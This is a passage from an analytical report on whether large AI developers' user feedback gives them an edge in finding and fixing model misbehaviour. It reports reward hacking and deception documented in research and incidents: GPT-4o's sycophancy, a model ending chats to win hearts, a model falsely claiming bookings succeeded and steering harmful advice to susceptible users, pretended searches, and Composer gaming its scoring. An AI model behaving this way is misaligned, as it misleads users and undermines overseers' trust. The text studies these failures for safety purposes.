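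The effect is close in size to the one Allcott and colleagues predicted for Bing, where a rise from 23.5% to 24.8% is a relative gain of about 5.5%. But the two figures measure different things, because Bing would receive raw clicks, while the Chinese company received finished suggestions, which reflect the leader's algorithm as well as its data. The 4.6% is therefore an upper estimate of the company's gain from the data alone.

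The loss also shrank, from 8–9% in the first three weeks to about 4% in the last few. Lei and colleagues think the company's own suggestions improved as it collected more clicks on them, and the loss was smaller for queries on which it had gathered more data. If they are right, relying on the leader had kept the company from learning as much from its own users. Sixteen weeks of its own data made up for about half of the loss. That is quick, but the company's search product had around 100 million monthly users.

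In the 2023 working paper, Lei and colleagues report that users who got worse suggestions in place of the leader's went on using the feature about as often as before, though they clicked on fewer of the suggestions and pressed the search button more. Bing could improve without gaining many customers, and this result shows that a product can also get measurably worse without losing them.

One of Klein and colleagues' arguments also depends on how much people respond to quality. Microsoft added a version of ChatGPT to Bing in February 2023, after investing $10 billion in OpenAI, and Google's share of the search market hardly changed. Klein and colleagues treat this as a test of whether algorithms or data matter more, and see the result as a sign that a better algorithm is not enough. But if people barely respond to quality, Google's share would have stayed the same whatever had made Bing better.

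Allcott and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence on whether Google will keep its market. For alignment, product quality matters whether or not it affects market share. If more feedback makes an AI system deceive its users less often, those users benefit even if none of them chose the system for that reason.

### How many searches are rare

The value of extra data depends on how much of a service's use involves tasks where more data still improves results. Estimates of this share for search vary widely.

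| Source | Which searches count | Share of all searches |
|---|---|---|
| Klein and colleagues | Those for queries that Cliqz's users typed about once a week | 74% |
| Allcott and colleagues | Those for queries with fewer than 100 searches on Bing in a year | 38.7% |
| He and colleagues | Those for queries on which two large engines would benefit significantly from more data | Perhaps 15% |

The figures differ partly because they come from search engines of different sizes. A query that appeared once in a week among Cliqz's users could have reached Google hundreds of times in the same week. Fewer queries are therefore rare for a leading engine, which is part of its advantage over smaller ones. The 74% describes the problem rare queries pose for a small entrant, and the lower figures describe it for large engines.

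Counting exact queries also overstates the problem of rare queries, because search engines learn from similar ones. He and colleagues give the example of "Pasadena Ethiopian Restaurant". Both engines seem to have answered this well the first time anyone typed it, because they had already handled many searches for Pasadena, restaurants and Ethiopian food. To measure how common this is, they grouped queries that had led people to the same pages. About 1.1 billion distinct queries reduced to some 118 million things people were looking for.

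Learning across queries helps an entrant answer many questions it has never seen before. It also helps the incumbent, because the links between queries come from clicks. When He and colleagues restricted the data, they found far fewer links. Allcott and colleagues' results changed little when they allowed for learning across queries in a separate calculation.

### More users or longer histories

The 1/√n argument applies to more examples of the same kind, such as more people typing the same query, but a firm can also learn more about each person. Using search data from Yahoo, Schäfer and Sapi (2023) found in *Complementarities in learning from data* that a search engine learns more from each additional user when it already knows more about its users.

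*Data Network Effects*, a 2019 draft of the paper, used data from 32 days in 2010, covering about 80 million searches by 29 million users. It measured quality by how often a search ended with a click on the top link. Among queries that started at 25% on this measure and had 10,000 searches during the month, quality rose by about 8 percentage points if the people searching were frequent users of Yahoo, but by only 4.8 points if they were infrequent users. According to the draft, this is because the engine learns more from a click when it can compare the person with others who have similar tastes.

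Additional searches still improved results by less and less for both groups, but results were better and improved faster when the engine had longer user histories. An entrant that matched Yahoo's number of searches for a query, but knew less about the people making them, would still have been behind. The study was observational, so frequent users may have differed in other ways, for example by typing clearer queries.

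In some cases, learning more about each person may not have diminishing returns. Schaefer, one of the economists behind the Yahoo study, worked out the mathematics in *When Should we Expect Non-Decreasing Returns from Data in Prediction Tasks?* (2025). In the simplest version of the model, each new fact adds more when the known facts already explain more of a person's behaviour, until there is nothing left to predict. If the facts overlap a lot, returns usually diminish at first and increase later.

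This could explain why some studies of personal data find diminishing returns. One study that Schaefer discusses used only nine facts about each person, which may have been too few to reach the point where returns start to increase. In Schaefer's own test, which used film ratings, predictions of what people would like were still improving at an increasing rate after 2,000 films, the most the data allowed.

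Experiments in retail and advertising confirm that personal data are valuable, but not that returns to data increase. Lei and colleagues cite two such experiments. At the Chinese shopping site Alibaba, people browsed and bought less when the site stopped using their personal data to recommend products. The effect was strongest for niche products, which resembles the pattern for rare queries. At Meta, advertisers paid more to win each customer when they lost data about what people did on other websites. Both experiments compare having such data with not having it, so they give only two points on the learning curve, which is too few to show its shape.

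In *A Theory of the Value of Data in Prediction* (2025), Colla Rizzi models how an incumbent with a large store of data can lose ground to a rival with better algorithms. In the model, data and algorithms make each other more useful when a firm has little of either, but a firm with a lot of one needs less of the other.

Developers of AI systems also gather both kinds of data. A popular chatbot collects short conversations from many people, while an agent that works for one company for a year collects a long history of one customer. Some misbehaviour may appear only in the long history. For example, an agent might report a task as finished in March and then redo it in June without saying so.

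### When no click marks the right answer

A click is a fairly good but imperfect sign that a link was useful, and a search engine gets one from most successful searches at almost no cost. The Yahoo data included experts' relevance ratings for 659,000 pairs of queries and links. *Data Network Effects* reports a correlation of only 0.45 or 0.55 between the click measure and the experts' ratings, depending on how the ratings were used.

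If the errors in clicks are random, a larger sample averages them out. Misbehaviour that deceives users produces errors that are not random. When GPT-5.1 pretended to have run a search, a satisfied user would have marked a dishonest answer as a good one, and so would the next thousand users. In a simple case, the error after n pieces of feedback is

b + c/√n

where c/√n is the random part and b is the part that comes from feedback that is wrong in the same direction every time. More users shrink the random part but leave b unchanged. The learning curve flattens, as it did for Cliqz's popular queries, but for a different reason. Cliqz's curve flattened because its results were already about as good as Google's, whereas a developer's may flatten while its system is still deceiving people.

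Feedback is also easier to act on in search than in alignment. The right page usually exists already, so the search engine only has to rank it higher. An AI developer that learns of a deceptive habit in its model has to find a way to train it out without creating another.

The contrast between popular and rare queries probably carries over better, because extra users help a developer mainly with unusual failures. Developers can also learn from related cases, much as search engines do. A developer that has seen its agent pretend to run a search might well check whether it also pretends to run code tests. The number of times a failure has occurred therefore understates how much a developer knows about it.

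The Cliqz experiment could be a model for measuring this directly. A developer could train copies of one system by the same method on 1%, 20% and 100% of its feedback, then ask investigators who don't know which copy is which to look for misbehaviour. The investigators would need the tool logs as well as the answers, because nobody can tell from an answer alone whether the search behind it took place, whereas Cliqz's raters could judge a link by opening it. If the copy trained on 20% misbehaved no more than the one trained on everything, an entrant with a fifth of the incumbent's users would be at little disadvantage, at least for the kinds of misbehaviour the investigators could find.

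## Training on user feedback and what it teaches

To act on user feedback, an AI developer has to change the model itself, whereas a search engine can move a link up the page. The developer must first decide what a thumbs up or an annoyed reply implies about the answer before it.

### From a reaction to a changed model

Developers begin with a model that has learned to predict text, and train it to imitate good answers from people or other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, the training program scores them, and the program adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's scores reflect whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, among other things. The weight OpenAI gives each factor affects how the model behaves.

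People's preferences usually enter through a reward model, a separate model that predicts how much a person would like an answer. To build one, the developer shows people two answers to the same request and records which they choose. The standard formula for such choices, the Bradley–Terry model, is

P(A beats B) = π(A) / (π(A) + π(B))

where π(A) and π(B) are positive numbers for the strength of each answer. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, describe how Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two AI models, uses the same formula to rank the models. A reward model gives each answer a score r, with π = e^r, so the formula becomes

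P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

People should choose an answer that scores 1 point higher than another 73% of the time, and one that scores 2 points higher 88% of the time. The developer adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The data show which answers people chose but not why, so if people often choose flattering answers, the reward model will score flattery highly.

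Chatbot users rarely compare two answers; they rate one or just reply. Instead of using comparisons, a developer can train the reward model to predict the rating, or have another model grade each answer by how satisfied the user seems.

A reward model only approximates what people want, so training hard enough against it produces answers that score well without being good. Developers limit this problem, called reward hacking, by penalising the new model for moving too far from the old one and by combining several kinds of score. Before a full release, they often run an A/B test, in which a random group of users gets the new model and the developer compares their ratings and habits with those of other users.

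### Training that needs few users

Some tasks need no human opinion because a program can check the result. GitHub tests new models for its coding assistant, Copilot, by accepting their suggestions and checking whether the code still builds and passes its tests, according to GitHub's *The road to better completions*. Other models can also supply the feedback. GitHub has a language model score suggestions for quality, relevance and helpfulness. For a related feature that suggests edits, it built an automatic grader so that it could train on far more code than it had labels for.

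A firm with few users can use both methods, so an incumbent's ratings matter less wherever those methods work well. The methods are harder to apply to customer service. *CARE* (2026), a project to replace the model behind a company's customer-service agent, found no program that could certify a whole conversation as correct, and a failure might come from the model, a tool or the agent's instructions. The project therefore relies on reviewed evidence rather than a single automatic score. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues point out in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that even in programming, it is much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it. Users' reactions are most valuable where success depends on what a particular person wanted.

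### What user data has added to capability

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, trained a small version of Llama, Meta's open model, on WildChat. WildChat is a public collection of more than a million conversations that people had with ChatGPT's models through a free service. In about a quarter of their messages, users asked again and gave feedback on the previous answer, such as a request for more detail. The researchers had Llama rewrite the answer using that feedback, then trained it to prefer the rewrite. A judge model rated Llama's answers better than ChatGPT's originals 32.5% of the time before training and 52% afterwards.

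Most of this gain did not depend on the feedback. Training on new answers that Llama wrote without seeing users' feedback on the old ones still raised the figure to 46.3%. The users' requests, together with an existing reward model that filtered out bad examples, accounted for about 70% of the improvement. The full method gained 23.4 points on the researchers' main test with this filter, but only 2.5 without it. A firm with many conversations but no good way to sort them would learn little from them.

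Cursor trains on live use much faster. Its coding model, Composer, proposes changes to a program, and the company observes whether people keep them. Cursor can release a retrained version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, this training raised the share of edits that stayed in the code by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied replies by 3.13%. These gains are small given that the training used billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process. Jackson and colleagues want the data to come from the version they are training, because older data makes the model more likely to overdo whatever earned a reward. The method therefore requires a steady flow of users, and an incumbent's archive of older data would be of little use.

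*AIGQ* (2026) reports similar evidence that fresh feedback helps. In a ten-day live test on the Chinese shopping site Taobao, daily retraining on clicks made people more likely to click on the site's suggested searches.

Cursor's later gains came more from other methods. Cursor credits the improvement in Composer 2.5 to larger-scale training, more complex simulated tasks and new techniques. It built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on Cursor's own benchmark, just behind Claude Opus 4.7 at 64.8% and GPT-5.5 at 64.3%. Cursor got this close to larger developers without their stores of chats, although its own users' reactions may have helped it choose what to simulate.

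GitHub's figures are larger but harder to interpret. With its new model for code suggestions, people accepted and kept 20% more suggested text. But GitHub trained the model on code from nearly 10 million repositories and synthetic examples as well as on users' reactions, and did not measure how much the reactions contributed. Many firms make little use of such reactions. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), a collaboration with eBay, attributes this partly to a lack of standards for collecting them.

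Chatbot Arena allows a more controlled comparison. Developers with models on the site receive visitors' requests and votes. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models that anyone can download had together received 29.7%. To test how useful the data is, the researchers trained three copies of one model for the same number of steps, each with a different amount of it.

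| Share of training data from the Arena | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-style requests | Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the data mostly helps a model do well on the Arena. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes there, so they have an interest in the result, but the flat MMLU scores support their conclusion. The Arena's visitors are also an unusual group. In one set of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions were about Star Trek and none mentioned Chaucer. But a multiple-choice exam is a poor test of whether a model has become better at answering what people ask, so the experiment does not show that the gain was useless outside the Arena. It also does not separate the value of the visitors' requests from that of their votes.

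### How the gains change with more feedback

Increasing the share of Arena data in the training mix from zero to 30% raised the win rate by 19.2 points, while going from 30% to 70% added only 7.2. Some of that slowdown may have come from losing the other training data that the Arena examples replaced. Judging by the length of training, the 30% share was about 50,000 examples, which even a modest app could collect within weeks.

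Studies of reward models have found similar curves. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the models' accuracy at predicting people's choices rose with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the paper's formula uses natural logarithms, each doubling of the comparisons added about one percentage point. A firm with 16 times as many comparisons as its rival would then be about 4 percentage points more accurate at predicting users' choices.

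*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) measures how good a model's answers can become when a developer selects them with a reward model. The researchers varied the number of comparisons used to train the reward model from 600 to 300,000, and judged the answers with a separate "gold" reward that stood in for people's true preferences. The best achievable result grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. On that curve, a firm that goes from 600 comparisons to 30,000 gets about two thirds of the improvement it would get by going to 300,000. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well and gives nearly the same fraction.

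The number of different users matters too. Jin and colleagues got better results from 1,268 users than from 10 users who had supplied about the same amount of data. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) also trained a better reward model when the same amount of data came from ten times as many users. This favours a firm with a thousand users over one with ten, but most commercial entrants have far more than a thousand. Neither experiment shows that a firm with a billion users benefits more from variety than a firm with ten million.

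Entrants can also learn more from each user rating. In *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026), a user rates one result for each task, and the agent makes further attempts while idle that no user has to rate. Others train without feedback from their own users, as *WorldPM* (2025) did with 15 million preferences from public forums.

All these curves measure how well a model satisfies people on typical requests. They are good evidence that an incumbent's lead in meeting ordinary preferences will be small, but they do not show how much additional feedback would help with rare cases or with faults that users do not notice.

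### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. Besides flattering people, it confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

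OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. In a more specific account on 2 May, OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this change and several others, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of the user made the sycophancy worse. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not report training the same update without the ratings, so it is uncertain how much they contributed.

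OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automatic test results looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update on the strength of the users' response, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

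The A/B test was badly suited to catching this problem because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the training. If users give flattering answers a thumbs up, a model trained on those ratings will learn to flatter them, and will then do well in a test that uses the same ratings. Testing the model on more users would not have fixed this, because it would only have measured more precisely how much they liked its answers.

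### Hearts and refusals

An experiment at Meta shows more clearly what happens as a developer gives users' reactions more weight. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can put a heart on an answer, and do so about once in every 1,000 messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a reward model to predict these hearts. They then trained three versions of a Llama model, varying only the weight given to hearts alongside helpfulness and safety, and tested each version on at least a million live prompts.

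| Weight on hearts | Hearts per 100,000 messages | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 110 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 128 | −16% | 2.8% |

The models became more cheerful and learned to say goodbye. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so a model can get more hearts by ending conversations. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said "bye" in message after message to a user who had not asked to leave. Safety scores fell in both versions that trained on hearts. Han and colleagues nevertheless say the 28% rise came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall in helpfulness.

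Users also tend to give negative feedback when a model correctly refuses a request. Peng and colleagues trained reward models on 186,000 answers from WildChat, labelling each answer by how satisfied the user seemed in the next message. They then used another model to find correct refusals that had annoyed the user and fix their labels, which changed about 572 labels, or 0.3% of the data. The smaller of their two reward models scored 90.4% with these corrections and 28.5% without them on a test of whether it rates a refusal higher when a request is sensitive.

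The corrections fixed the users' bias against refusals but made the reward model favor refusals too often, a drawback that Peng and colleagues do not discuss at length. On harmless requests, where the model should prefer a helpful answer to a refusal, it scored 72% with the corrections and 97% without them.

Positive feedback has a related flaw. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that requests leading to praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because users praised models for going along with improper requests. It also found that refusals made up less than 3% of answers, and were about as common among answers that drew complaints as among others. Most complaints are therefore about something other than refusals, but Peng and colleagues showed that a few hundred bad labels can do considerable damage. Having more users would not correct this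 bias. A model with written instructions did correct it, and an entrant could use one too.

### Models that learned to manipulate

Six months before the GPT-4o update, an experiment using the same kind of feedback had produced much worse behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small Llama model, which had already had safety training, on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users.

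In one setting, users asked the model to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool failed. Users could not see the error and tended to rate the model badly if it reported it. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip. As with GPT-5.1's pretended searches, the user sees only the answer and cannot tell that the model's account is false.

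In another setting, simulated users talked about temptations such as drugs or violence. Most gave good ratings to sensible advice, but some rewarded the model for encouraging them to give in. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from details of their background and gave harmful advice almost only to them. It scored about the same as before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

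One attempted remedy, mixing in ordinary safety training, barely reduced the harmful advice even when it made up three quarters of the data, though it did improve scores on the standard tests. The other used a second model to remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking case, this stopped the outright lies, but the trained model began discouraging people from booking instead. That is harder to spot, so a developer who relied on the filter might believe the problem was solved.

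Williams and colleagues used language models in place of real users, including the users who rewarded harmful advice, so the experiment cannot show how common such people are. It does show that a model trained on ratings can learn to find them if they exist. The model was also trained for little besides high ratings, whereas commercial developers combine ratings with scores for helpfulness and safety.

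Later evidence from real users confirms the general mechanism but does not show models targeting particular users. GPT-4o began to flatter users and Meta's chatbot began to end conversations too early, which are much milder faults than encouraging addiction. However, Han and colleagues looked for changes mainly by reading examples and measuring how positive the tone was. Those methods would probably have missed a model that treated one user in fifty differently.

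### Whether better behaviour wins users

If people preferred better-behaved systems, a lead in alignment would attract users, whose feedback would extend the lead. Some evidence supports this for answers that users can judge themselves. On a test that pits accurate answers against more polished but worse ones, Peng and colleagues' larger reward model scored 69.7%, while the best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8%. Peng and colleagues suggest that this is because people complain about long, wrong answers. Feedback from ordinary users evidently taught the model something about accuracy, although it did worse than most of the others on a different benchmark.

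Consumers seem to reward bad behaviour when it is more pleasant than good behaviour. OpenAI's test users liked the sycophantic GPT-4o. At Meta, new chatbot users whose rate of giving hearts on their first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in their second week. People who already like a chatbot may both give hearts and come back, so this does not prove that making a model warmer retains users. But it does give a company a commercial reason to train for hearts, even if the model becomes somewhat less helpful.

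Evidence about business buyers is less direct. Programmers keep using the code an assistant writes, which gives them time to discover its faults. GitHub first designed Copilot to get as many suggestions accepted as possible, and found that this could favour short, simple ones. Developers said this was not what they needed, so GitHub began to measure how much of the accepted code developers kept. Cursor similarly measures whether edits survive. Unlike a thumbs up, both measures can reflect faults that programmers discover later. But neither would penalise an agent that wrote good code and lied about having tested it.

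A business may also find it expensive to leave a chatbot that has adapted to its work, even after discovering that it misbehaves. Hagiu asks how easily a firm could move from ChatGPT Enterprise to Anthropic's equivalent. If switching is hard, a better-aligned rival would mainly attract businesses that have not yet chosen a supplier. Some businesses may instead use their own models, as the company in *CARE* did. Once its old model was gone, new records came only from the replacement.

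Jackson and colleagues offer a more hopeful argument for large firms. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but real users are trying to get work done and will object, so each attempted hack becomes, in effect, a bug report. Two examples come from Composer. Cursor had been discarding cases with broken tool calls, so Composer learned to make such calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it a bad score. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose points for code it had not written. Cursor noticed the second habit when the share of replies with edits fell, and changed the scoring to stop both.

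OpenAI also found its mistake within two days of the full release, and a firm with few users might have taken longer to recognise a pattern. But by then the update had reached hundreds of millions of people, and a handful of expert testers had already sensed a problem without feedback from those users. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release over such concerns even when A/B tests look good. A rival can adopt the same rule without first making the same mistake.

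Scale gives a firm a clearer advantage in measuring small changes. Meta's 9.7% rise in hearts was barely distinguishable from chance with a million prompts per version. With 100,000, even the 28% rise would not have met the usual standard for statistical significance. But more precise measurement can mislead a firm when users reward harmful behavior. If a model manipulated 2% of its users and they gave it a thumbs up, its average rating would rise, and a larger test would make the developer more confident about releasing it.

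## How the scale of use reveals rare failures

A large number of users also lets a developer see failures that a smaller firm might never come across. Suppose a system fails in a particular way in a share p of its conversations, independently from one conversation to the next. The chance that one conversation avoids the failure is 1 − p, and the chance that n conversations all avoid it is (1 − p)^n. A developer with n conversations therefore has a chance of

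1 − (1 − p)^n

of seeing the failure at least once. This reaches 95% when (1 − p)^n falls to 0.05. For small p that happens at about n = 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

A failure that occurs on average once in 10 million conversations has a 9.5% chance of appearing in a million conversations and a 95% chance of appearing in 30 million. In 100 million, it is almost certain to appear and will occur ten times on average. Even after a million conversations without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below three in a million.

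ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026). The table shows how long it would take a firm of that size and two smaller firms to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure, if each message counts as one trial.

| Failure rate | 2.5 billion messages a day | 25 million a day | 250,000 a day |
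|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 2 minutes | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 17 minutes | 29 hours | 4 months |
| 1 in 1 billion | 29 hours | 4 months | 33 years |
| 1 in 10 billion | 12 days | 3 years | 330 years |

For any one failure, then, the incumbent's advantage is that it finds the failure sooner. An entrant with a hundredth of the use can easily tolerate a delay of a day, but not one of three years, because the entrant will have replaced the model long before then.

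The formula assumes that the failure is equally likely in every conversation at every firm, which is often wrong. An entrant whose agents do payroll all day could encounter a payroll failure within a week, while a much larger general chatbot might take months. One example is also rarely enough to estimate how common a failure is or to train it away. For a 95% chance of seeing at least ten examples, a firm needs about 15.7/p conversations, about five times as many as for one example. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies a similar idea to machine learning in general, with a measure of how much of a system's use falls in situations that have too few examples in the data.

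### How many kinds of failure remain unseen

How many kinds of failure a developer has seen depends on how quickly their frequencies fall from the most common kind to the rarest. Suppose the most common kind occurs in a share c of conversations and the k-th most common in a share c/k², so that the tenth is a hundredth as common as the first. After n conversations, the developer will have seen most of the kinds with an expected count above one, which are those where cn/k² > 1, or k < √(cn). The number of kinds seen therefore grows roughly with the square root of n.

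*Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes* (Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman, 2007) gives exact results for large n. In this case, they imply that the number of kinds seen is about √(πcn), and the chance that the next conversation shows a new kind is about ½√(πc/n). The results below assume that the most common kind occurs once in 1,000 conversations.

| Conversations | Kinds of failure seen | Chance that the next conversation shows a new kind | Share of all failures that belong to known kinds |
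|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 56 | 1 in 36,000 | 98.3% |
| 100 million | 560 | 1 in 360,000 | 99.8% |
| 10 billion | 5,600 | 1 in 3.6 million | 99.98% |

Returns diminish steeply here. The first million conversations reveal a new kind of failure every 18,000 conversations on average, while the next 99 million reveal one only every 196,000. Yet an incumbent with 100 times as many conversations as an entrant always knows of about ten times as many kinds. If both firms grow a hundredfold, from 100 million and 1 million conversations, the gap between them widens from about 500 kinds to about 5,000. An incumbent can therefore keep its lead despite diminishing returns, and whether the lead or the diminishing returns matter more depends on how useful it is to know about the additional kinds.

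The square-root rule depends on the assumed frequencies. If each kind of failure were half as common as the one before, a hundredfold increase in use would add only six or seven kinds, however many the developer already knew. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on the real pattern. An AI judge looked for concrete failures in the 1,033 sessions that had scored badly, out of 5,001 coding sessions by real users, and the failures fell into 538 kinds. If frequencies halved each time, about a thousand failures would have included only ten or so kinds. This suggests that many kinds of failure are rare, although the researchers grouped AI-written descriptions by similarity, and broader groups would have given fewer kinds.

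A developer can estimate the chance of seeing something new from the number of things it has seen only once. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes this rule, called the Good–Turing estimate. It says the chance that the next example is new is about equal to the share of examples so far that have occurred exactly once. In the example above, about 28 of the 56 kinds would have appeared once in the first million conversations, so the estimate is 28 in a million, or about 1 in 36,000, which agrees with the table. According to *The Statistical Compass* (2026), one analysis of Shakespeare's works used the same reasoning to conclude that he probably knew at least 35,000 words that do not appear in them.

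The guarantee on the Good–Turing estimate is too loose for very rare failures. For a million conversations, the error bound in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* works out to about half a percentage point, nearly 200 times the estimate. A developer that checks the estimate repeatedly and releases its model as soon as the figure looks low may also be misled by chance. Li and colleagues devised an upper bound that remains valid however often the developer checks it. When they applied it to the coding sessions, they needed an average of 3,045 sessions to establish that the next one had less than a 10% chance of showing a new kind of failure. That is a modest assurance, because at most about a fifth of the sessions contained any failure.

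### When rare failures do the most harm

The incumbent's additional knowledge is worth more if rare failures do more damage than common ones. It looks almost worthless in the last column of the table above because that column treats all failures as equally harmful. The next table compares how much expected harm a developer could prevent by fixing every kind of failure it has seen after 100 million conversations and after 1 million.

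| A failure that is 100 times rarer does | Harm the developer with 100 million conversations could prevent |
|---|---|
| The same harm | 1.6% more |
| 10 times the harm | About 50% more |
| 100 times the harm | 10 times as much |

In the middle case, each hundredfold increase in use uncovers about as much preventable harm as the one before. In the last case, every kind of failure causes the same total harm however rare it is, so a developer that knows ten times as many kinds can prevent ten times as much harm. This goes further than the finding for search engines, where additional data had more effect on rare queries but a wrong result for a rare query did no more harm than any other wrong result.

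The harmful failures that remain may be rare, because developers tend to find and fix the common ones first. But many rare failures are trivial, such as an odd turn of phrase in an unusual language, so rarity alone is a poor guide to which faults deserve attention.

The incumbent also discovers these failures only after they affect its users. A firm with 100 million conversations learns of a one-in-10-million failure because it has happened to about ten people, while a firm with a million conversations has probably harmed nobody in this way. If the failure is severe, such as giving working instructions for a weapon, discovering it in use is too late, so a method that finds it before release is more valuable than feedback from any number of users.

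### From occurrence to detection

A developer catches only a share d of the failures that occur, so the number of conversations needed for a 95% chance of catching one rises from 3/p to 3/(pd). Suppose that one in 100 users who encounter a certain failure notices it, and one in ten of those complains. Complaints then reveal one failure in 1,000, and a developer that relies on them needs 30 billion conversations instead of 30 million. Complaints will never reveal a failure that users cannot notice, such as GPT-5.1's pretended searches.

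By the same formula, an entrant can make up for having fewer users by catching a larger share of its failures. A firm that catches half of its failures learns of them as quickly as one that catches 0.5% but has 100 times the use.

A detector that catches more failures usually raises more false alarms. Suppose 100 million conversations contain 10 real failures, and the developer's detector finds all of them but wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000. It raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alert in 1,000 is real. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each alert, checking them all takes more than 800 hours, or about five months of one person's work.

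More users do not improve these odds, because false alarms and real failures increase together. An entrant with a million conversations would have about 100 false alarms to check, and nine times out of ten there would be no real failure to find. An incumbent that can check only 1,000 alerts would get that many from 10 million conversations and would expect to find one real failure among them. Its other 90 million conversations would add nothing unless it hired more reviewers or built a better detector. A second detector that wrongly flagged only 1% of the false alarms would cut them from 10,000 to about 100. But if each detector misses one real failure in ten, the two together miss about one in five, and they may make the same mistakes.

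Li and colleagues found that a large supply of sessions can also reduce the number of trusted labels needed. In one version of their method, a cheap and fallible program labels every session, and a trusted reviewer checks a random selection to correct for the program's errors. This version needed 896 trusted labels and 8,943 sessions to reach the same 10% threshold, instead of 3,045 of each. That benefits a firm with many sessions, though even a small entrant can probably collect 9,000. The method works only if every real failure has some chance of a trusted check. If reviewers look only at sessions the program flags, they will never find a kind of failure that it always misses.

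Some failures can be detected only by comparing many conversations. Suppose a shopping agent should choose equally often between two equally good suppliers, but picks one of them 52% of the time. Each choice looks reasonable, so reading individual conversations more carefully would not reveal the bias. A developer would need about 4,900 comparable choices for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual level of statistical significance, and about 490,000 if the agent picked that supplier 50.2% of the time. Greater scale is therefore an advantage in finding such failures, but the developer must still think to compare the choices.

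Other failures become visible only later. An agent may write code with a security flaw that an attacker exploits after six months. The conversation looks like a success at the time, and a developer that keeps chats for only 30 days will have deleted the record before the attack. To learn from such cases, the developer needs a way to connect later damage to the agent's earlier work, and a business customer that reports back may be more useful for this than a million anonymous users.

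### Searching for failures without users

A failure can be rare because few people make the request that causes it, or because the model seldom gives a bad answer to a common request. A developer without users can investigate rare answers by putting the same request to its model thousands of times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues did this with 313 harmful requests in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), randomly sampling 10,000 answers to each request, or about three million per model. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. Across the 10,000 samples, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the figure rose from 1% to 27%.

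Rare requests are harder to find, because someone has to think of them. Developers use people and programs to search for requests that make a model fail, a practice called red teaming. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a search can turn up failures too rare to matter in practice, and can miss others by looking in the wrong place. The search also does not show how often a failure will happen. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) explains that a search that favours requests likely to cause failures no longer reflects how often such requests occur.

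Weighted sampling, which statisticians call importance sampling, recovers the frequency. Angell and colleagues make an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity, and collect answers from that version. They then count each harmful answer x with the weight

P(x from the real model) / P(x from the unsafe version)

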